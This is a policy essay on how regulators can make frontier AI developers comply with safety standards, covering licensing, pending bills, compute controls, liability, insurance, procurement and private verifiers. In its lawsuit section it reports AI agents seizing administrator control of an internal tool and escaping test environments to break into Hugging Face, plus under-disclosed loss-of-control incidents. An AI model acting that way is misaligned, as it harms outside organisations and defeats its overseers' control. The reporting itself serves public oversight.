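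Aviation regulators encourage reporting by treating honest mistakes differently from misconduct. If American pilots report their own errors to a NASA-run system within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise them for inadvertent violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine developers for incidents they report promptly, unless a deliberate breach caused them.

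Developers that confess to deliberate breaches should get a reduced penalty instead of immunity. In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can encourage offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence, by fining them slightly less than they would expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. The illustrative developer has a 30% chance of losing $10.7 billion if it cheats and stays silent, an expected loss of about $3.2 billion. A fixed penalty of just under $3.2 billion for developers that confess would make reporting attractive and still take away the whole gain from cheating.

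The discount should apply only if the developer reports before the regulator begins to investigate. Whether it encourages reporting depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be caught. A developer that puts the chance at only 10% expects to lose about $1.1 billion by staying silent, so it will not pay $3.2 billion to confess. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators raise the developer's estimate of that chance, so they can encourage reports even when they find nothing themselves.

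## Attach safety conditions to a licence

Under a licensing law, a developer needs a licence to train or release a frontier model, and gets one only by showing that it meets the safety standard. A developer that refuses to take part therefore has no right to do either. A regulator that relies on fines and stop orders instead must find and prove a breach, and the developer can usually keep selling its model in the meantime.

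A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when the evidence is thin. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If nobody could yet tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, it would probably stay on the market, whereas a licensing system would keep it off until the developer produced evidence that it was safe. American law already puts the same burden of proof on companies that want to run nuclear reactors.

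A licence easily satisfies the participation condition, because a developer that stays out loses its whole frontier business. It also makes open refusal easy to detect, but it does less about fraud. If the regulator catches only 30% of developers that forge their test results, deterring the illustrative developer still requires a threatened loss of about $10.7 billion, roughly what seven months without a licence would cost it.

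### Where the idea came from

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an influential early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly once they exist. Regulators would therefore need safety standards and ways to see what developers were doing and make them comply. One way to make them comply was to require licences, and another was to let a supervisory authority punish breaches. Some of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and the paper itself warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

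Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime in a legislative outline that September. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, later drafted a full model bill that included hardware monitoring and emergency powers (*A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*). None of these proposals became law, leaving the voluntary commitments in their place.

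### Three things to license

A regulator can license the company, a training run or the release of a finished model. Each licence stops a different kind of danger.

| Licence | What the developer has to show | What a refusal stops | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Good security, competent staff and access for inspectors | All of the company's frontier work | Too drastic a sanction for most breaches |
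| Training run | A plan for containing the model and points at which training will pause for tests | The creation of a model that could escape, be stolen or do harm inside the company | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Release | Test results and working safeguards | Sale and public access, and internal use if the law covers it | Comes too late for harm during training and testing |

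A release licence alone would probably not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, because the models entered other organisations' systems from test environments. A training licence could have required the developer to keep those environments off the internet. But a regulator deciding whether to license a training run has to rely on tests of earlier models and on forecasts, which can be wrong. It should therefore permit training only up to a stated point, then test the partly trained model before letting the developer continue.

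Licensing all three lets the regulator respond proportionately to most problems. For example, it can block one model whose safeguard has failed while the company continues to sell its others.

### From threshold to reinstatement

A licensing scheme could work as follows:

1. The law sets a threshold, such as 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that expects to cross it registers before training starts.
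2. The developer applies for a licence. It describes the planned model, the data centre, the dangers it expects and the executives responsible.
3. It submits evidence that it meets the standard, including the original test records as well as its own summary. The regulator repeats some of the tests.
4. The regulator grants the licence with conditions that an inspector can check. It might require the developer to keep the weights on isolated machines, or to admit evaluators by a certain date.
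5. Inspectors visit the company, sometimes without notice, and compare its computing records with what it declared.
6. If the developer breaks a condition, the regulator suspends the licence concerned. American administrative law generally requires a written warning first and a chance to put things right, except where the breach is wilful or public safety requires faster action.
7. The developer gets the licence back by passing the tests it missed. Suspensions shouldn't simply expire, because a developer could then wait them out.

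The standard in the third step determines how much safety the licence provides. If each developer wrote its own standard, the regulator would be licensing companies to follow their own frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders on 16 September to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. The government could do this by defining hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, health and security agencies publish such levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. It models them on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

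### A developer that refuses an evaluation

Suppose the illustrative developer holds a company licence and a permit for the first half of a new model's training run. To continue past that point, it must admit government evaluators by 1 March. It refuses, saying the tests would expose trade secrets.

- On 1 March the deadline passes. The developer may not start the second half of the run, because the permit never covered it.
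- On 2 March the regulator sends a written warning and allows 14 days for a reply. It offers to let the evaluators work on the developer's own machines under a confidentiality agreement.
- On 16 March the regulator suspends the permit and notifies the cloud company that supplies the computing. The developer has to preserve the model's weights and its records.
- On 26 March a judge hears the developer's appeal. The developer can argue that the condition was unlawful, but the regulator has to show only that the evaluation didn't happen. It doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous.
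- On 17 April the developer gives in, and the evaluators begin two weeks of tests.
- On 1 May the model passes. The regulator restores the permit and adds a condition that evaluators may return every month.

Each day of delay costs this developer $50 million, so the two months between 1 March and 1 May cost it about $3 billion. If it had admitted the evaluators on time, the two weeks of tests would have cost about $0.7 billion. Its customers keep the older models throughout, because those have their own release licences. If the developer had secretly continued the run after 16 March, the regulator could have suspended the company licence, putting sales of the older models at risk too.

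The outcome depends on whether the regulator is willing to keep the permit suspended. A developer that expects the government to lift the suspension within a week may well refuse the next evaluation too.

### What made security rules stick in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, studied seven American regimes that enforce security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Four elements were critical to compliance: a lead body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; checks such as audits and inspections; and penalties, including the loss of benefits already granted. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent. A licence supplies the last element because the regulator can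 revoke it, but a regulator with no inspectors would have to rely largely on developers' word that they meet the conditions.

The legal authority to enforce licence conditions also has to last. In July 2023, Congress let the federal anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants expire. Inspectors could no longer enforce security plans at more than 3,000 high-risk sites, although the chemicals were as dangerous as before. An AI licensing law with an expiry date would carry the same risk, and it would give developers a reason to stall as the date approached.

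RAND's report also outlines three regimes for AI. In the strictest, developers of high-risk models would register, assess themselves and submit a security plan. A new institute in the Commerce Department would review the plan and then inspect the developer. It could order corrections, impose rising penalties, publicise a breach or suspend the developer's operations. The other two regimes are a certificate for selling to the federal government and a certification scheme run by the industry.

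Mitch and colleagues rate the government-enforced regime highest for security and likely compliance, because it covers every high-risk developer, but they also rate it the heaviest burden on industry. Opt-in schemes are less burdensome, but they can't demand much without driving firms away. These ratings are judgements about designs that nobody has tried, and they concern protection against theft, misuse and compromise. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still release a dangerous model, so an AI licence also needs conditions on the model's behaviour.

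### Three proposals before Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release that Targeted News Service carried the same day. The Act is the closest of the current proposals to a full licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do much of the assessment. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach, under which developers voluntarily submit models for testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wanted to change the reliance on voluntary testing. He welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require them at every company.

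The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. A licence for public release would miss the danger from internal use, since a developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems.

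The draft goes further on training than the other bills. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluator, could require a developer to state and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. In practice, the powers would work much like conditions on a training licence, though CAISI would need a reliable measure of capability growth before it could enforce a limit on it.

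The sponsors released an outline on 19 November. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which a developer could release several generations of models.

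Hawley and Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and every developer above a computing threshold would have to take part before putting a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would start within 90 days of enactment, much sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. A year later, the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

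The bill requires developers to take part in testing and give the department what it asks for, but it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model even after an alarming test result. This makes the bill weaker than a licence, although officials would at least know about the danger before the release.

| Proposal | What a developer has to do | What happens to one that ignores it |
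|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | It has no right to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Admit government evaluators and meet federal standards | It faces civil penalties, and the commerce secretary can block the release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing before putting a model on the market | It may not put the model on the market, and pays at least $1 million for each day of violation |

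Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, gives the daily fine. At the minimum rate, the illustrative developer would pay 2% of the $50 million it gains from each day of early release. Other bills set higher fines, but these still fall short of that gain. The July FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, with criminal liability for wilful defiance. A proposed "kill switch" law, outlined in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, would fine them up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. A rich developer could treat any of these fines as a fee for operating without permission, so the government also needs a way to stop an unlicensed model from running.

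### How to keep an unlicensed developer from operating

Training a frontier model takes many chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what a widely used Nvidia chip of 2023 could do. A developer would need fewer of the newer chips, but would still have to buy or rent them from one of a few suppliers.

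A licensing law could bar cloud companies from renting out more than a set amount of computing for AI training unless the customer appears on a public register of licences. If the regulator suspended a licence, it would update the register, and the cloud company would have to stop the customer's training run. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order took a step in this direction. It required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, until Trump revoked the order.

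Chip sellers could check the same register before delivering a large order. Export controls already require them to check some foreign buyers, and a domestic rule would extend similar checks to customers in the United States. That rule wouldn't affect chips a developer already owned, so the law would also have to require owners of large clusters to register them and admit inspectors.

Some developers supply their own computing. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, and xAI has built a very large data centre in Memphis, so no outside supplier could cut either of them off. Inspectors would have to visit their data centres and compare electricity use and computing records with the declared training runs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to rival developers, which gives them a motive to interpret a rival's suspension broadly. They should act only on the regulator's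 register and have no discretion.

The last point of control is distribution. Most users reach a model through app stores, cloud marketplaces and business software companies, and a law could forbid these distributors to offer unlicensed models. Congress used this method against TikTok in 2024, threatening app stores with penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they carried the app after a deadline. Apple and Google removed it in January 2025, but restored it the next month after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. Pressure on distributors can therefore work within days if they believe the government will enforce the law. It does little about a model whose weights are already public, or one that the developer uses only internally.

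### Objections to licensing

Critics most often complain that licences protect incumbents. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation to keep competitors out. A $20 million application would cost the illustrative developer 0.04% of its yearly revenue, but would cost a firm with yearly revenue of $500 million 4%. Large developers can also lend experts to the regulator and later hire its staff.

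These dangers are real, but a company that writes the rules can benefit by making them weak as well as by keeping competitors out. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Leaving the standard to voluntary promises doesn't solve this problem, because the companies then write all of it.

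Legislators can reduce the advantage that licensing gives incumbents by exempting developers far from the frontier, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and disclosing every meeting between the regulator and a company. A start-up that trains a model as dangerous as an incumbent's should still meet the same safety standard, since its small size does not protect the public, but the government could pay for its tests.

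Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge an application. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, says there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even a model's cyber and biological capabilities. The framework would have CAISI develop them later, together with the companies it measures. Definitions are slow to settle too. The Institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

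This is a strong reason to begin with conditions that inspectors already know how to check, such as security, access for evaluators and honest records. A regulator could add limits on capabilities as the tests for them improve. The regulator also needs money. According to LawAI, the bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year. The illustrative developer gains the same amount by releasing a model two days early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an AI regulator could do the same through a compulsory levy.

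The June draft also relied on private expertise. It would have required every large developer to retain an assessor licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Aviation shows the risk of relying on private experts. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Independent assessors would be better placed than employees to resist pressure from a developer, but the regulator would need enough experts of its own to notice when an assessor was wrong.

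Of the objections to licensing, delay has the clearest cost. If the regulator takes a month to read an application after the safety work is finished, an honest developer loses $1.5 billion. That is about seven times the $0.2 billion it expects to lose from false sanctions in the running example, so slow reviews could do more than wrongful penalties to turn careful firms against the scheme. Slow reviews could also delay useful models, including those that find and repair security flaws.

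The Food and Drug Administration faced similar complaints about new medicines. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and the agency aims to decide most standard applications within about ten months. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so an AI regulator would have to decide in weeks. It could do that if its evaluators monitored the model during training and had most of the evidence before the developer applied.

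The law also has to specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If the licence takes effect automatically, a developer can submit thousands of pages at the last minute and wait for the deadline to pass. But an understaffed or hostile regulator can block a safe model indefinitely if the application just stays pending. A better rule would keep the model off the market but let the developer ask a court to order a decision within days.

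Finally, developers may stay just below the threshold. They could split one training run into several, find methods that need less computing, or train a small model on the output of a larger one. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years and fall below the threshold. A threshold in dollars has a similar weakness. The kill switch bill would generally cover models developed with more than $100 million of computing, and that sum buys more each year as chips improve. The bill would also apply only to developers with at least $500 million of yearly revenue from those systems, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would be exempt.

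Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, a model trained with at least 10²⁴ operations would start in a medium tier, but a model with a capability that could pose major security risks would go into a higher one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. Mowshowitz thought the computing threshold was too low, but a low threshold does less harm if it only requires developers to register. Epoch AI's May 2026 count suggests that a registration threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered about eighteen models, compared with three at 10²⁶. The regulator could briefly test registered models and require a full licence only for the dangerous ones. It should also add together the computing used in linked training runs, so that developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting a run.

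## Use liability, insurance and purchasing to reward compliance

Where legislators won't pass a licensing law to keep outsiders off the market, courts, insurers and large customers can still make compliance worth more than non-compliance. The incentives they create add to b + s, the benefit of membership plus the burden on outsiders. This sum has to reach about $3.2 billion before the illustrative developer does better by joining and complying than by staying out. Each mechanism also needs a public rule, because private parties can reward a compliant firm only if somebody has defined compliance and can check it.

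### Liability and safe harbours

Under American negligence law, a victim who shows that a company's carelessness caused an injury can recover damages, even if the company never promised to be careful. Suppose the illustrative developer expects to pay $1 billion a year in damages and legal fees even when it does all its safety work, since careful firms also have accidents. Skipping the two months of work adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion in court, which raises its expected costs by another $1 billion. Its gain from skipping the work then falls from $3 billion to $2 billion, and the penalty needed to deter it falls from $10.7 billion to $7.1 billion.

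A safe harbour protects a firm from some of this liability if the firm can show that it met a stated standard. Ohio created one for data breaches in 2018. A firm there can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Firms that fall short remain fully liable, so staying outside the standard becomes relatively more expensive.

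A safe harbour can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on what a developer must show to qualify. The table assumes that it halves the damages a developer pays and that a lawsuit always reveals when a developer has skipped its safety work.

| Rule | Damages an honest developer expects | Damages a cheat expects | Penalty still needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $1 billion | $2 billion | $7.1 billion |
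| Protection for any developer with a certificate | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Protection only for a developer that proves in court it did the work | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $5.4 billion |

Both kinds of safe harbour are worth $0.5 billion a year to an honest developer. But if a certificate is enough to qualify, a developer that obtained one dishonestly is protected too, which makes cheating more attractive than it would be with no safe harbour. Legislators should therefore make the developer prove its conduct in court. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents during a lawsuit, which makes a breach harder, though not impossible, to hide.

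A weak standard protects careless firms even when they are honest about what they did. If the law limited liability for any developer that followed its own safety framework, the illustrative developer could follow its two-week framework and halve the damages it would face for skipping the rest of the safety work. Ordinary negligence law doesn't let an industry set its own standard. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although few tugboats carried them. A safe harbour based on common practice among AI developers would reverse that rule for them.

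The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, had a similar weakness. It would have protected AI developers from many claims over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their products, mainly in return for publishing documents about how the models work and where they fail. Those documents would help a doctor choose a model, but publishing them wouldn't require the developer to fix anything.

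American law on medical devices offers a better approach. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full safety review, which took about 1,200 hours on average. In 1996 it had refused the same protection to devices that passed a quicker review, which took about 20 hours and focused mainly on whether a device resembled an older one. An AI law could likewise reserve its strongest protection for models that an independent body has tested thoroughly.

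### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack

Two lawsuits over OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face are testing how far existing law reaches without an agreed standard. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, brought the first in San Francisco Superior Court in a complaint dated 29 September 2026. California's attorney general brought the second in the same court on 16 November. Both suits name OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. Neither is a class action, and both are at an early stage.

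LASST's argument, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes it, combines three California statutes:

- The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer system without permission or cause such access. LASST says OpenAI did so through its agents.
- Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
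- The Unfair Competition Law allows a private party to sue over unlawful business conduct, but only if that conduct injured it. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the hack.

LASST may find it hardest to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The Civil Code section removes one defense, but OpenAI can still dispute what it knew and could foresee. The most useful evidence against the company is the order of events. According to the complaint, agents seized administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the second escape was unforeseeable after it restarted its tests despite such a warning, but a court may still decide that it didn't know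 its agents would attack Hugging Face. LASST's claim of injury has some support. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

The attorney general doesn't have to show any injury to his own office. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that his suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court finds that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, this gap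 will probably be an important reason.

The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The court order is therefore likely to matter more than the fines, because a judge could forbid the company to run such tests without specified safeguards.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents also reached employee records at other organisations, including names and birth dates. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer faces, and calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". Other developers have disclosed similar incidents. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it shows a drawback of enforcing safety one lawsuit at a time, since each suit burdens one developer while its competitors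 carry on.

LASST seeks only court orders and its legal fees, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. Companies that depend on frontier developers as customers or partners may be reluctant to sue them, and if they don't, even a strong liability law costs a careless developer little. Legislators can help by letting public officials recover damages for harm to third parties.

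### Insurers as inspectors

A victim can collect only what the developer can pay. A law could address this by requiring anyone who trains or releases a frontier model to carry, say, $2 billion of liability insurance. An insurer that might lose $2 billion has good reason to examine the developer's security and test records before selling a policy, to charge careless firms more and to cancel the policy if it finds a serious problem. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company built its business on this idea in 1866, when boiler explosions were common. Insurers also have more reason than auditors to be careful, because they lose their own money when they are wrong.

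Lower premiums alone would do little to make the illustrative developer comply. If careless firms had a 5% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim and careful firms had a 2% chance, fair annual premiums would be $100 million and $40 million. The $60 million difference is 2% of what the developer gains by skipping its safety work. Refusing to insure the developer is a far stronger sanction, since each month off the market costs it $1.5 billion. But refusal keeps the developer off the market only if the law makes insurance compulsory. The insurer would then have something close to the power to license, so the developer would need a way to appeal.

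The largest AI disasters would cost more than insurers can pay. In a $100 billion disaster, a $2 billion policy would cover 2% of the damage. The insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $98 billion, so its inspectors will concentrate on smaller and more frequent accidents. AI risk is also hard to spread, because insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

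Governments have stepped in before when insurers withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses so that insurers would cover it again. A similar guarantee for AI should charge developers a fee that rises with risk, so that taxpayers don't insure the most careless developers for free.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests another way to make developers pay for uninsurable risks. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages based on the larger danger. The Hugging Face hack exposed five customer datasets, so ordinary damages would probably be modest. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider what the same failure might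 have done at a hospital or power company. But judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which would be difficult.

### How nuclear operators combined inspection and insurance

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the three kinds of pressure the institute combined.

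The first was peer review. About every two years, a team that included staff from other companies' plants visited each plant, watched operators at work and rated its performance. The institute disclosed the ratings to the industry's chief executives but not to the public, so a badly run company was embarrassed in front of its peers. An insurer that the operators owned jointly also took the ratings into account in its premiums, which added financial pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant, reinforced both kinds of pressure.

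The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the last part mattered. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and within months the company's chief executive and president had left. Peer pressure became effective once the owner needed the commission's permission to restart. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell across the industry during the 1980s, but the commission was also tightening its own rules, so nobody can say how much the institute contributed.

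Nuclear operators also pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available. A similar law could require six frontier developers to promise $5 billion each, which would create a pool of $30 billion and give each developer a financial reason to worry about accidents at the other five.

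But the electricity companies that owned these plants in the 1980s mostly served separate regions and didn't compete for customers, so they could share their methods and criticise one another with little risk to their business. Frontier developers are rivals, and one that reviewed a competitor's model might learn its secrets or exaggerate its faults. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill noticed the same obstacle in 2011, when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. AI developers would need reviewers employed by an independent body, not lent by rivals.

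### Contracts for compliant developers

Governments can also refuse to buy AI from developers that don't meet the standard. Mitch and colleagues outline a scheme modelled on the federal authorisation programme for cloud services. An independent assessor would examine each developer. The scheme would have three levels of requirements, depending on how sensitive the government's data was. An agency could suspend or revoke the authorisation of a developer that fell short. Mitch and colleagues rate both the security and the likely compliance as medium, because a developer can decline to sell to the government.

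In the running example, a month off the market costs the developer $1.5 billion in profit on about $4.2 billion of revenue, or about 36 cents of profit per dollar of lost sales. At that rate, a $200 million contract would be worth about $70 million in profit. If the rule also covered government contractors and publicly funded hospitals and universities, and they made up 4% of the developer's revenue, access to them would be worth about $700 million. For purchasing to provide the full $3.2 billion, it would have to cover about $8.9 billion of yearly sales.

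Contracts also help expose cheating. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. An engineer who knew a developer had faked its tests would therefore have a large financial reason to report it. Damages on a $200 million contract could reach about $600 million, well above California's $1 million fine for breaching SB 53.

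### A buyer that punishes restraint

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that a government can also use its purchasing power against a developer that limits how customers use its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms didn't let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

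Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the later events, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term within three days, but Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The exclusion also covered defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

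Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two legal grounds. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled one unlawful in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review. Four days after the ruling, Amodei signed the White House accord alongside Trump.

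The Pentagon had a reasonable interest in the terms on which it bought software, since an army may not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the software can support. It could have satisfied that interest by buying from another developer. Calling Anthropic a supply chain risk went further because it also affected the company's sales to others. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

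Anthropic's limits on military use weren't part of the White House accord or the Seoul commitments, so the Pentagon did not punish the company for keeping either promise. But another developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a government's request is expensive. If similar treatment cost the illustrative developer 2% of its sales, it would lose about $0.4 billion a year. A purchasing law should therefore state the safety criteria in advance and forbid agencies from cutting a developer off from other customers merely for following them.

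### Private verifiers

Customers and courts need somebody to tell them which developers comply. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators to do this. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the required results, and could lose their licences if their clients fell short.

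California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass that year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. An early version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Because certification brought this protection, a lenient certifier could have weakened developers' legal liability as well as the inspection of their models.

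Evidence from other industries suggests that lenient verification is a serious risk. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that private garages passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Drivers could take their business elsewhere if a garage failed them. A frontier developer has far more money at stake than a driver, and verifiers may have only a handful of developers to serve, so losing one client could ruin a verifier.

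Changing how verifiers are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. An AI regulator could copy all three changes. Developers would lose the freedom to choose a verifier, which Clark and Hadfield saw as the source of innovation, but the regulator could preserve some competition by assigning more work to verifiers that performed well.

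Measuring that performance is harder for AI than for air pollution. Catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier could go for years without an accident among its clients. The regulator could instead give verifiers a test model with a hidden dangerous capability and see who finds it. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), a game-theory model of regulatory markets by Paolo Bova and colleagues, warns against paying verifiers only for each unsafe developer they catch, because verifiers stop investing in better methods once developers learn to behave well around them. It recommends paying verifiers consistently and withholding the money from any that miss something they should have found.

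### The "race to the top"

Reputation might reward careful developers without any of these institutions. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and thinks the effect is strongest when the careful company is also the leading one. He accepts that competition also pushes standards down.

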